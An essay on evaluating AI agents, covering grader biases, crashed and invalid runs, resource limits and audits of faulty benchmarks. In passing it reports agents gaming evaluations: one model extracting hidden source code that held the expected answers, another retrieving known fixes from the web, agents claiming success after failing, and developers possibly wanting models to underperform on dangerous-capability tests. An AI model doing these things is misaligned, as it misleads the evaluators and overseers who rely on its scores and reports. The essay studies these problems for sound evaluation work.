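*Hindsight bias* means overestimating how predictable an event was after learning that it happened. Baron and Hershey describe a 1975 experiment in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff told people the outcome of a situation and asked what probability others would have given that outcome without knowing it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities given by people who did not know the outcome.

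The two biases can distort a grade separately. In the case of the agent that ordered 600 parts at a stale price, a grader with hindsight bias reads the invoice and wrongly decides that any competent agent would have suspected the price. A grader with outcome bias may accept that the agent had no way of knowing and still mark the order down because it was expensive. A better estimate of what was foreseeable would correct only the grader with hindsight bias. Baron and Hershey stated the odds in their experiments to isolate outcome bias, since people have little room to overestimate a risk they know is 8 per cent.

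### Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence on whether language models share these biases as graders is indirect. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) studied models that learn from their own runs. Some agents write a short lesson after a run and read it before later ones, so a lesson written after bad luck could lead to worse decisions.

Nakayashiki created 256 routine tasks, each with two tools and a log of at least 180 past runs per tool. The better tool had worked in 80 to 93 per cent of its runs, and the worse one in 50 to 70 per cent. In a scripted earlier run, an agent chose the better tool and it failed by chance. A model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then chose a tool for the next run, given both the lesson and the log. The 11 models tested chose the worse tool in 11.6 per cent of cases, compared with 0.4 per cent when an irrelevant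 note replaced the lesson.

Six of the models showed a clear effect, and in the other five it was below 10 percentage points. The average effect was about 18 points when the log contained no statement about whether failures were independent, and 4 points when it contained one saying that they were. Without that statement, a recent failure could have indicated a continuing fault, so avoiding the tool was not clearly a mistake. The 4-point effect is therefore the better evidence of an error.

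Nakayashiki cites a 2024 experiment by Almeida and colleagues in which language models judging legal responsibility showed a much larger hindsight effect than people did.

Model graders also react to how an agent describes its result. Advani compared failed runs in which the agent admitted the failure with failed runs in which it claimed success, and the graders rated the honest runs as more likely to be failures. This is not strictly outcome bias, because the graders were asked whether a run had failed, not whether the decisions were good. But the effect is similar if the same score is also used to judge decision quality, because an agent that admits failure scores lower than one that claims success.

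Telling a model grader to disregard information may not work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), seven of eight models scored the same texts lower when the prompt included details of an earlier score. The researchers tested an explicit warning on only one combination of model and task, and it did not reduce the effect.

A model may also have learned the outcome from its training data rather than from the log. *HindsightBench* (2026) tests whether models use later information when they reason about a dated decision, such as what to trade in September 2008. A model could do the same when it grades a well-known incident that appeared in its training data.

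None of these experiments had a model grade the same decision under two different outcomes, so they do not show whether model graders have the same outcome bias as people. An evaluator could test this easily by copying a set of logs, changing only the final entries, and comparing the grades for the earlier steps.

### When an uncontrollable event belongs in the evaluation

The *controllability principle* in management accounting is that managers should be judged only on results they can control. A shop manager might be judged on overtime but not on the rent that head office negotiated. Applied to an agent, the principle seems to support leaving outages out of the grade.

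A company that applied the principle strictly would have little left to evaluate, because nearly every result depends partly on something the manager can't control. A common solution is to keep the result and adjust the standard. For example, a flexible budget compares a factory's costs with what they should have been at the volume it actually produced. Taking volume into account makes the evaluation fairer, even though the factory manager may not have controlled it.

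In 1979 the economist Bengt Holmström worked out when such a figure is useful. In his model, an employer cannot observe how hard a worker tries, so pay has to depend on the result, which is partly luck. Call the worker's action *a*, the result *x* and some additional signal *y*. The signal adds nothing if

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x; a)

Here *f* is the joint probability of the result and the signal, given the action. The action appears only in *h*, which does not contain the signal, so once the employer knows the result, the signal adds no information about the action: P(y | x, a) = P(y | x). If that equation does not hold, the employer can design a better contract by using the signal.

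The worker has no control over a signal y if it is equally likely whatever action a the worker takes, so that P(y | a) = P(y). Such a signal can still be informative once the employer also knows the result.

In an invented example, an agent handles a booking either carefully, with checks and retries, or carelessly, and the evaluator initially considers the two equally likely. The booking service works normally in 70 per cent of runs, has a brief fault that a retry can usually overcome in 20 per cent, and is down completely in 10 per cent. The agent has no influence over the state of the service.

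| State of the service | Careful agent fails | Careless agent fails | Chance that a failed run was careless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 10% | 30% | 75% |
| Brief fault | 20% | 90% | 82% |
| Down | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Unknown to the evaluator | 21% | 49% | 70% |

The last row averages the others, weighted by how often each state occurs. An evaluator who knows only that the run failed should put the chance that the agent was careless at 49 / (21 + 49), or 70 per cent. If the log shows that the service was down, the chance returns to 50 per cent, because every agent would have failed. If the log shows a brief fault, the chance rises to 82 per cent.

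The example meets Holmström's condition for a useful signal. The service is down in 48 per cent of the careful agent's failures and 20 per cent of the careless agent's, so the probability that the service was down, given a failure, depends on how the agent acted. The evaluator should therefore use the state of the service, even though the agent could not control it.

The example also shows why an evaluator should not discard every run that contains an environmental failure. Runs with a fault that the agent could overcome are the most informative in the set. A careful agent gets through a brief fault 80 per cent of the time and a careless one only 10 per cent, so a pass during a brief fault raises the chance that the agent was careful from 50 to 89 per cent. A pass on a working service raises it only to 56 per cent.

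The signal can come from outside the agent's own log. If every other agent that used the service in the same hour also failed, those failures are evidence of an outage that the log may not have recorded.

Holmström's theorem is about paying a worker who dislikes risk, where the employer gains by making wages depend less on luck. An AI agent needs no protection from an uncertain wage, but the same condition determines whether a signal is informative. To remove the effect of an outage from a grade, the evaluator therefore has to record the outage and take it into account when grading.

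### The argument that only outcomes matter

None of this refutes the "a win is a win" view that only results matter. Customers left without a flight are equally stranded whether the agent or the booking service was at fault. They cannot buy the agent's decisions separately from the servers it depends on, so a score that excludes outages does not describe the product they use.

Excusing failures the agent could not control can also weaken the incentive to prepare for them. If runs with outages do not count, a developer who wants a high score has little reason to add retries, find a second supplier or save copies of the work. An agent trained on such a score might learn to blame its tools. Agents sometimes do this even without a score that encourages it, as the false alarms in Kraishan's experiment showed.

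Baron and Hershey accept a similar argument about punishment, although they think the outcome of a decision is irrelevant to its quality. They note that it is usually hard to find out what a person knew, and that severe consequences are a clue to negligence. Even when the facts are known, punishing people more for worse results may set a clearer precedent.

The argument from reliability is probably the strongest. Services fail in ordinary use, and much of an agent's value lies in how it responds when they do. A test that removed every fault would favour agents that work only in good conditions.

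These are good reasons to measure outcomes, but they do not justify using the outcome as the only score. Over many runs, the careful agent in the example passes 79 per cent of the time and the careless one 51 per cent. If the careful agent moves to a worse booking service, which works in 50 per cent of runs, has a brief fault in 20 per cent and is down in 30 per cent, its pass rate falls to 61 per cent. If the careless agent moves to a service that never fails, its pass rate rises to 70 per cent. Customers would then be right to prefer the careless agent's system, but a developer would be wrong to conclude that the careless agent is better, because the careful agent would pass 90 per cent of the time on the service that never fails.

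Penalising bad luck also creates poor incentives. In Nakayashiki's experiment, a chance failure led some models to abandon the more reliable tool. The rate of choosing the worse tool fell from 11.6 to 7.5 per cent when the instructions for writing lessons also told the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand. It fell to 3.1 per cent with a neutral instruction that was the same after successes and failures and let the model recommend no change.

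An evaluator can meet the argument from reliability by recording the outage and the agent's response to it as two separate findings.

### Two questions and two scores

Graders should score the quality of the agent's decisions separately from how well the whole system serves its users. The system score should include every kind of run users would experience, with outages about as common as in real use. It is the score to use when deciding whether to deploy a system. The decision score is more useful for choosing or improving the agent. An outage affects it only by changing what a good response would have been.

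*OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, uses a grading method that suits a decision score. At each step, a model grader identifies the subgoal that the agent is pursuing and decides whether it is feasible at that point. The grader judges whether the agent made progress only if the subgoal is feasible, so an agent doesn't lose marks for failing to log in when a server is down.

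If the grader is supposed to assess decisions, it also needs to be asked about them, even when the whole log is available. In *trajectory-judge*, some runs contained errors that left the final reply unchanged, such as a refund of the correct amount issued without the required eligibility check. A model that saw only the request and the reply flagged these runs no more often than the correct runs they came from. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these errors and none of 100 correct runs. When it saw every step but was asked only about the reply, the gap between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs was 69 percentage points instead of 100.

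Evaluators can reduce outcome bias by hiding the outcome from the person or model that gives the decision score. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) tells its model grader to assess each step using only the evidence the agent had at the time. Cutting the log off at that step is probably safer than relying on this instruction, since both people and models can fail to ignore what they have seen.

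A grader can usefully judge an agent's steps without knowing the outcome. In *AgentVidBench* (2026), a test in which agents answer questions about videos, the grader scores the agents' steps without being told the right answer. It still gives substantially higher scores to runs that end in a correct answer. Good decisions and good results go together often enough that a large gap between a run's score for its steps and its score for its outcome is worth investigating.

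Hiding the outcome can lead the grader to overlook an error when the log is incomplete, because a bad result may be the only sign that the agent missed something. One solution is for the grader to score the decisions before learning how the run ended. The grader could then lower the decision score only by pointing to information that the agent had or could have obtained at the time. If the grader finds no such information, a bad ending is a reason to look for more evidence, but not to change the score.

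Preparation is harder to credit. An agent that makes a backup before a risky change gets the same result as one that does not, unless something goes wrong. In a short test nothing may go wrong, so the backup may never raise the system score. It can raise the decision score, but only if the grader has a view of which precautions a competent operator would have taken without knowing whether they would be needed.

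## Whether to exclude, repeat or count runs that broke down

An *invalid run* is one that cannot be used to judge the agent because the test itself broke down. If the machine running the booking test had lost power at 10:02:40, the log would end while the agent was waiting for a reply. Nobody could know whether the agent would have looked for the reservation or sent the false message.

The timeout at 10:03:01 did not make the real run invalid, because the agent received the error and the evaluator can grade how it responded. Even a run that broke down can support part of a verdict. If an agent deletes the wrong folder and the machine fails a minute later, the evaluator can still see the agent's error in the log, but not whether the agent would have restored the folder. If the test breaks down after the agent has finished, for instance because the grader crashes, the agent's work may be intact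 and only the verdict missing.

An evaluator can treat an invalid run in five ways.

| Choice | Effect on the score | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure | The run stays in the total and adds no pass | The agent may lose marks for the evaluator's broken machine |
| Drop it | The run leaves the total | An agent gains if its crashes came in runs it would have failed |
| Repeat it | A new run takes its place | Some runs get a second chance and others don't |
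| Repair it and continue | The agent resumes from a saved state | The saved state may be incomplete |
| Leave it unscored and report the number | Same as dropping it | Readers get a range instead of a single figure |

### How the choice can reverse a ranking

Suppose two agents each attempt the same 100 tasks once.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 60 | 55 |
| Failures | 30 | 20 |
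| Crashes | 10 | 25 |
| Score if crashes count as failures | 60% | 55% |
| Score if crashes are dropped | 60/90 = 66.7% | 55/75 = 73.3% |
| Score if crashes count as passes | 70% | 80% |

Agent A leads by 5 points when crashes count as failures, and agent B leads by 6.7 points when the evaluator excludes them. Without any crashes, A would have scored between 60 and 70 per cent and B between 55 and 80 per cent. These ranges overlap, so the counts alone do not show which agent is better.

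Dropping the crashed runs amounts to assuming that they would have passed as often as the finished ones. For B, that means about 18 of its 25 crashed runs would have passed. If the same share *q* of each agent's crashed runs would have passed, A's score is 60 + 10*q* and B's is 55 + 25*q*, so B is ahead only if *q* is more than one third.

The non-profit evaluator METR (2026) faced a similar choice when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the time a human expert would need for a task that the model is predicted to complete half the time. In the disputed runs the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these runs as failures, which is METR's standard method, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Dropping them gave 71 hours, with a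 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, and left no data for several informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

### When dropping runs is safe

Let *c* be the share of runs that crashed, *s* the pass rate among the finished runs, and *q* the share of crashed runs that would have passed. Without crashes, the agent would have scored

(1 − c) · s + c · q

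Dropping the crashed runs gives a score of *s*, which is too high by c · (s − q). If only 20 per cent of B's crashed runs would have passed, B would have scored 60 per cent without crashes, so dropping those runs overstates its score by 13.3 points.

The error disappears when *q* equals *s*. An evaluator can expect this only if the crashes were unrelated to the agent's choices or its chance of success, as when a power cut stops runs at random. An agent that starts twenty processes at once is more likely to run out of memory than one that starts them one at a time. If the evaluator drops the runs that crashed for this reason, the score leaves out the consequences of the agent's own decisions.

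Dropping crashed runs can distort the score even when the agent did nothing to cause the crashes. Hard tasks tend to take longer, which leaves more time for a machine to fail. Suppose an agent would pass 90 of 100 short tasks and 30 of 100 long ones, for a score of 60 per cent. An unreliable server stops 10 short runs and 40 long runs at random. The agent then passes 81 of the 90 remaining short tasks and 18 of the 60 long ones, or 99 of 150. The score rises to 66 per cent because short tasks make up a larger share of the runs that count.

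The evaluator can correct this by calculating pass rates for short and long tasks separately and giving each group its original weight, which restores the 60 per cent. The correction fails if every run of some task crashed, because that task then has no pass rate to weight.

Human test-takers can create the same bias. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, most of its estimates of how long a task takes an expert average the times of successful attempts only. Someone who gave up after six hours might have needed ten, so leaving out such attempts could make hard tasks look shorter than they are. (METR thinks its estimates are probably too long overall, because the people it hires know less about the context than someone doing the job would.)

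Crash rates can help an evaluator judge whether the agents' own behaviour contributes to the crashes. If A and B were equally likely to crash, a gap as large as 10 crashes in 100 runs for A and 25 in 100 for B would arise less than 1 per cent of the time. But this calculation assumes that runs crash independently. A single outage during B's half of the test could stop 20 runs at once, so the comparison is informative only if the evaluator mixed the two agents' runs over the same period.

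### Why repeating runs can inflate a score

If an agent passes 60 per cent of its runs and the evaluator repeats every failed run once, keeping the new result, the agent passes 60 per cent of the remaining 40 per cent as well. Its score rises to 84 per cent even though the agent has not improved.

Looking for breakdowns only among failed runs has the same effect, but milder, because it corrects failures caused by a fault and misses passes caused by one. In its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reviewed failed runs by hand and found seven problematic tasks. Excluding them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR kept the lower figure as its main result and called the review of failed runs alone "a highly biased procedure".

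Repeating only the crashed runs is fairer, and it preserves the mix of short and long tasks. But it inflates the score if the agent's choices cause the crashes, because each repeat gives the agent another chance to pick a method that works. Suppose an agent uses a method that needs too much memory in half of its runs and always crashes, and uses a method that needs less in the other half and passes 80 per cent of the time. It scores 40 per cent if crashes count as failures. With one repeat of each crashed run it scores 60 per cent, and with unlimited repeats it scores 80 per cent, the same as if the evaluator had dropped the crashes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Handling Errors*, part of the documentation for Inspect, describes this risk and advises evaluators to check afterwards whether repeated runs had different results from the others.

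Repairing a run and continuing it avoids this problem because the agent keeps the choices it has already made. METR's evaluation tool, Hawk, can save a run's state at intervals and resume the run after a crash, as METR's *Checkpointing & resume* explains. This feature is off by default, and most agents do not yet support it. The saved state also leaves out the files in the agent's workspace unless someone has listed them for saving. A resumed agent could therefore look for a file that its transcript shows it created and not find it, in which case the repair would have caused a new environmental failure.

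If only the grader broke, the evaluator can fix it and repeat the grading without running the agent again. Hawk allows this if it saved the agent's finished work. This is the safest repair because the agent gets no second attempt.

### What Inspect does with a broken run

Under the UK AI Security Institute's *Scoring Policy*, Inspect's grader, called a scorer, can return a verdict on a test item, raise an error because scoring failed, or mark the item as unscored because it could not reach a verdict. Only items with a verdict count in the denominator.

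| Item | What the scorer does | In the denominator? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Returns "correct" | Yes |
| 2 | Returns "incorrect" | Yes |
| 3 | Raises an error | No |
| 4 | Marks the item as unscored, because the grader model's reply was unreadable | No |

Accuracy is therefore 1/2, if the evaluation continues after the error. Inspect also has an option to score a run that broke down while the agent was working, based on the state the agent had reached. If item 3 had broken down this way and its partial state was incorrect, accuracy would be 1/3.

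Inspect's standard scorers mark an agent's answer incorrect if it doesn't follow the required format, but an item goes unscored if the grader model's verdict is unreadable. A reason code in the log lets other reviewers tell the two cases apart.

The published count of unscored items can miss broken runs. If an agent attempts an item twice and Inspect marks one attempt correct but leaves the other unscored, the default calculation gives the item full marks and does not count it as unscored. To find such runs, a reviewer has to count individual attempts in the log, which keeps the original results.

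The evaluator also decides how many errors to tolerate. By default, Inspect stops the whole evaluation at the first error. The evaluator can instead set a maximum share of runs with errors, such as 10 per cent, or a maximum number, or let the evaluation continue regardless of errors. Inspect doesn't repeat broken runs unless asked, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect eval-retry*. When it repeats one, it keeps the original error in the log.

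Some runs hang every time, so repeating them could go on forever. After the evaluation software crashes, the evaluator can set Inspect to record unfinished runs as errors and stop repeating them. A separate setting limits how many runs Inspect can record this way, so that an outage affecting most of the test isn't mistaken for a completed evaluation.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Errors and Limits* explains that Inspect does not treat running out of time as an error. A run that reaches its limit on time, messages or tokens still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect". *Exception Handling*, the guidance for MASEval, a software library for benchmarking agents, recommends excluding timeouts. If an agent spent an hour repeating the same useless steps, Inspect would usually mark the run incorrect, while MASEval's policy would leave it out of the score. Inspect's policy can also mark an agent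 down when a slow server used up the hour, though a limit on working time reduces this problem.

MASEval also suggests a simple rule for attributing a failed tool call. If the agent's input fails the tool's checks, the error is counted as the agent's. If the input passes and the tool then fails, the error is counted as the environment's. In MASEval's example, 60 of 100 tasks succeed and eight are excluded, so the success rate is 60/92, or 65.2 per cent. The rule is easy to automate, but a valid command can still be a bad decision. If an agent installs a huge library and exhausts the machine's memory, the failure would be attributed to the environment because the input was valid. Inspect's policy can lead to a similar mistake, since it treats a dead container (the isolated environment in which the agent's programs run) as a malfunction.

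### METR's rules on spurious failures

In 2024, METR published example guidelines for estimating the most a model could do with a moderate amount of extra training and better tools. METR had not yet run a full evaluation under them and described its recommendations as informed guesses. The guidelines divide failures into three groups:

- *Spurious failures* have little to do with the model's underlying ability. A small fix removes them, and the same fix works on nearly all tasks.
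- *Real failures* have no obvious fix, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for one task that may cause trouble on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens.

The guidelines class every bug in the agent's software, the task or the infrastructure as spurious. Their examples include a crashed run, a wrong time limit and a wait so long that whatever the agent was working on expired. Evaluators can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch the fault and continue the run, or count the run as a success. They must leave in the score any real failures that still occur in the final test.

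METR counted a broken run as a success to avoid underestimating abilities that might be dangerous. For the same reason, its guidelines class refusals and giving up early as spurious failures, since neither shows that the model can't succeed. An evaluator grading the agent's decisions, however, would often call giving up early an agent error.

The guidelines also treat a drop in the total score after excluding or repeating runs as a warning sign. A developer may want its model to look less capable in a test for dangerous abilities. On a public leaderboard, developers have an incentive to score high, so exclusions that raise the score deserve more suspicion.

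METR currently fixes spurious failures on a small set of development tasks before the main test, then runs the agent six times on each test task, for about 1,000 runs in total. It often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag possible cheating, and several people review the flagged runs before changing any scores. METR's description of this process includes no rule for a run that keeps crashing.

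METR (2026) announced in January that it had moved its time horizon tests from its own software to Inspect. Hawk, which runs Inspect, retries a failed set of runs up to ten times by default, according to METR's *Eval Set Config Reference*. It can also cap an evaluation's total spending. When the evaluation reaches the cap, Hawk cancels unfinished runs without scoring them, though the evaluator can raise the cap and resume them. Publishing the results without resuming would probably over-represent short runs, because long ones are more likely to be unfinished at the cap.

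### Anthropic's experiment with memory and processing power

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) provides the best evidence on whether crashes are unrelated to an agent's choices. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark that recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task, the scores it got did not match the official leaderboard. As many as 6 per cent of tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability to solve the task.

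The cause was how Anthropic enforced the recommendations. A container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit, equal to or higher than that amount, at which the system kills it. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a brief spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's provider tolerated such spikes.

Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. It gives these figures for three of them.

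| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Change in success from the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: exactly the recommended amount | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

The fall in errors from 5.8 to 2.1 per cent was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the success rate did not clearly rise. Anthropic found that most of the runs that crashed under the strict setting would have failed anyway. Excluding them would therefore have inflated the score, because that treats them as if they would have passed as often as the other runs. Counting them as failures would have been more accurate, even though the evaluator's own settings caused the crashes.

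Above three times the recommended amount, extra resources began to help the agent solve tasks. Errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had passed, those runs would explain only 1.6 points of the gain. Anthropic attributes the rest to methods that work only with generous resources, such as installing large software packages and running memory-intensive tests. No rule for handling crashed runs could correct for this, because many of the affected runs did not crash.

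In one task, bn-fit-modify, the agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical description of how variables depend on one another. Some models begin by installing several large data-science libraries. This works with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which takes much less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which models pass.

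Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in its other models, though the size varied. It has not rigorously tested models from other companies. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software problems. Across 227 problems with ten runs each, the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the baseline memory. Anthropic suggests being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 percentage points unless the resource settings are documented and matched.

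An "out of memory" error can therefore be noise or a result of the agent's strategy. If a container crashes during a brief spike in a run that otherwise used little memory, and a repeat gets past the same point, the crash was probably noise. The agent's strategy is the likely cause if the container crashes at the same installation command in every repeat, while agents whose methods use less memory finish.

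If a run crashes because it exceeded a memory limit the agent had no way to find out about, the crash can count as a failure in the system score without lowering the decision score.

### A rule to fix in advance

An evaluator comparing agents could adopt the following rule for the system score before running any of them. The percentages and the number of repeats are suggestions.

1. Give every agent the same resources, with a kill limit above the guaranteed amount, and publish both figures. Mix the agents' runs over the same period.
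2. Have someone who does not know which runs passed check every run that contains an infrastructure error and record its cause.
3. If the agent's actions caused the breakdown under the published limits, count the run as a failure.
4. If the log shows a cause independent of the agent, repeat the run from the start, at most twice. Keep the first result that finishes, whatever it is.
5. If the cause is unclear, or the repeats also break down, leave the run unscored.
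6. If only the grader failed, repair it and repeat only the grading.
7. Publish the passes, failures, unscored runs and repeats for each agent, with the lowest and highest scores that the unscored runs allow.
8. If more than 5 per cent of any agent's runs remain unscored, fix the harness and repeat the whole test for every agent.

Tasks that are broken for every agent need separate treatment, since repeating them will not help.

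Suppose the evaluator applies this rule to agents A and B. The logs show that A caused three of its ten crashes, machine failures caused six, and one has no clear cause. B caused 17 of its 25 crashes, machine failures caused six, and two have no clear cause. After the repeats, each agent has passed four of the six runs interrupted by machine failures and failed the other two.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
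|---|---|---|
| Passes | 64 | 59 |
| Failures | 35 | 39 |
| Unscored | 1 | 2 |
| Possible scores | 64–65% | 59–61% |

The ranges no longer overlap, so A is ahead whatever would have happened in the unscored runs. But its lead is only a few points and could still be due to ordinary variation between runs.

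## Faulty tasks and faulty graders

A test can finish without an error and still produce the wrong verdict. Suppose the booking service had worked, and the agent had booked the €118 flight and told the customer so. If the task's author had copied the wrong flight number into the answer key, the grader would still fail the agent. Unlike a crash, this fault would leave a log that looks normal. To find it, someone would have to compare the instruction, the search results and the answer key.

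In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sort benchmark faults by whether they occur in the reference answer, the grader, the instructions or the environment. They used language models to cross-check these parts in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, and the benchmark's authors confirmed 12 defects. In one task, the instructions pointed to one data file but the reference solution used another. In a second, the instructions asked for drugs in SMILES, a text code for molecular structure, but the grader searched for drug names, so an agent that followed the instructions would have failed.

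The benchmark's creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed these tasks several times. Tu and colleagues suggest that task writers who have a solution in mind do not notice what their instructions leave out.

It is hard to say how common such faults are. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) reports a model's audit of the files of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The model flagged a major fault, meaning one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7 per cent of the tasks, ranging from 13.2 per cent in mathematics to 42.2 per cent in safety and alignment. Many of these may be false alarms. In a separate check, an auditor that also read agents' logs found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had identified independently, but only 58.3 per cent of its findings matched one of those faults. Some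 of the others were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

### The audit of τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues audited the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench using logs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each task, the agent talks to a customer simulated by a language model, looks up and changes database records, and must follow a written company policy.

They began by looking for tasks on which fewer than 5 per cent of attempts succeeded and which the more capable agents failed relatively more often. A task can have a low success rate because it is hard, but stronger agents should then do better on it. But if the answer key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids, the agents that follow the policy best will fail most often.

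These patterns helped them write a rubric for two model judges, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each run, a judge received the transcript, the policy and the answer key, and worked through four questions:

1. Did the benchmark mark the run as a failure?
2. Did the agent comply with the written policy?
3. Did the agent reasonably follow the customer's instructions?
4. Is the failure best explained by an ambiguous instruction, or by an answer key that conflicts with the policy or with the data the tools returned?

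The judge reported a faulty task only if every answer was yes, and had to cite evidence from the transcript.

The researchers then checked each task by hand and found 25 of the 50 faulty.

| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict with the policy | 9 | The answer key includes a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| Ambiguous instructions | 8 | The customer's instructions do not specify which reservation to cancel |
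| Database or grading error | 8 | The tool for upgrading a cabin changes only the price |

GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 faulty ones, and Sonnet flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. The judges missed few faulty tasks, but they would have wrongly rejected some sound ones if nobody had checked their lists. Human reviewers can also disagree. An earlier review by Amazon AGI flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were on Kirgis and colleagues' list.

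The audit measured performance as pass^5, an estimate of the share of tasks that an agent would complete five times out of five. If an agent passed *c* of its *n* attempts at a task, the task contributes

C(c, 5) / C(n, 5)

This is the number of ways to choose five passed attempts, divided by the number of ways to choose any five. An agent that passes eight of ten attempts at a task scores 56/252, or 22 per cent, on that task. The agent's pass^5 is the average of these scores over all tasks.

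When Kirgis and colleagues removed the 25 faulty tasks, half of the total, the mean pass^5 across the 13 models rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent. These figures imply that the agents had averaged only about 1.6 per cent on the faulty tasks.

The corrected score may now be too high, because the rubric's first question excluded every successful run. If an agent passed one of the remaining tasks after breaking a rule that the grader didn't check, the audit would have left that pass in place.

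The paper recommends four principles for analysing logs:

1. Define what the analysis is meant to test. A search for rare dangerous actions must avoid missing any, while an estimate of how a behaviour affects success also has to limit false alarms.
2. Confirm that the log contains the essential parts of the run, such as the full instructions.
3. Write a rubric and check the resulting labels against human judgement, preferably on runs that did not help to shape the rubric.
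4. Relate the labels to outcomes. Count how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed runs before estimating its effect, and make no causal claim without an experiment or something close to one.

A rubric that stops at every successful run makes the count in the fourth principle impossible.

### The SWE-bench audits

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real problem in an open-source project. The agent receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and its change counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Many of these tests were written for the project's own fix, so they can depend on details missing from the description. In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

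OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 of those 500. OpenAI chose the tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found material faults in at least 59.4 per cent of the tasks:

- In 35.5 per cent, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", which the description did not mention, so many valid solutions failed.
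- In 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functions that the description omitted. One project's fix had addressed three problems, and the tests covered all three, but the description covered only one.
- The remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI selected, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. The selection favoured tasks with unfair tests, because strong models tend to fail them. The figure corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of all 500, which is a minimum for the full set. The other 362 tasks probably contain few tests that reject correct work, since o3 kept passing them, but they may contain tests that accept wrong work. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate audit that found tests that accept wrong work in 26 of the 500 tasks.

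OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* examines the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a coding benchmark. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks, which were then reviewed in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the 731). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and found 249 broken (34.1 per cent). OpenAI therefore estimates that about 30 per cent of the public tasks are broken.

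This estimate covers the whole public set, so comparing it with the 59.4 per cent would not show that Pro is the better benchmark. It may also be too low, because nobody reviewed in detail the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. It does not cover the benchmark's private tasks. Both audits come from a company whose models are scored on these benchmarks, so it has some interest in finding that failures were unfair.

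### Faults that raise scores

An environmental failure, as defined earlier, lowers the agent's chance of success. Tests also contain faults that raise it. Evaluators are less likely to notice these faults because they seldom investigate a pass.

Zhang and colleagues tested graders with artificial attempts, which let them check passes without waiting for an agent to exploit a fault. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, they prepared four types of attempt:

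- the reference solution
- an empty attempt, in which the agent does nothing
- near-misses, with one step missing or one value slightly wrong
- harmless variants, such as the reference solution with an extra lookup

A sound grader accepts the reference solution and its harmless variants and rejects everything else. The official graders met this standard on 89 tasks. On 33 others, the grader rejected the empty attempt but accepted at least one near-miss. On the remaining 24, all airline tasks, the reference solution made no change to the database, and on 23 of these an agent that did nothing would receive full marks.

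No grader rejected a harmless variant, which seems to conflict with Kirgis and colleagues' finding that good work often failed the airline tasks. The two studies used different benchmark versions and different methods. Zhang and colleagues built their attempts from the reference solutions, so they could not detect errors in those solutions.

Unfair tests can also favour an agent that has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, its written reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the task description left out, along with the software version that introduced it. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had learned about the fix in training.

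An agent may also find an existing answer during the run. Cursor, which sells a competing coding model, Composer 2.5, audited 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the agent had retrieved the known fix, instead of deriving it, in 63 per cent of the successful runs. It usually found the fix on the public web, and sometimes in the project's stored history. The auditor was an AI agent that read each trajectory without being told whether the run had passed.

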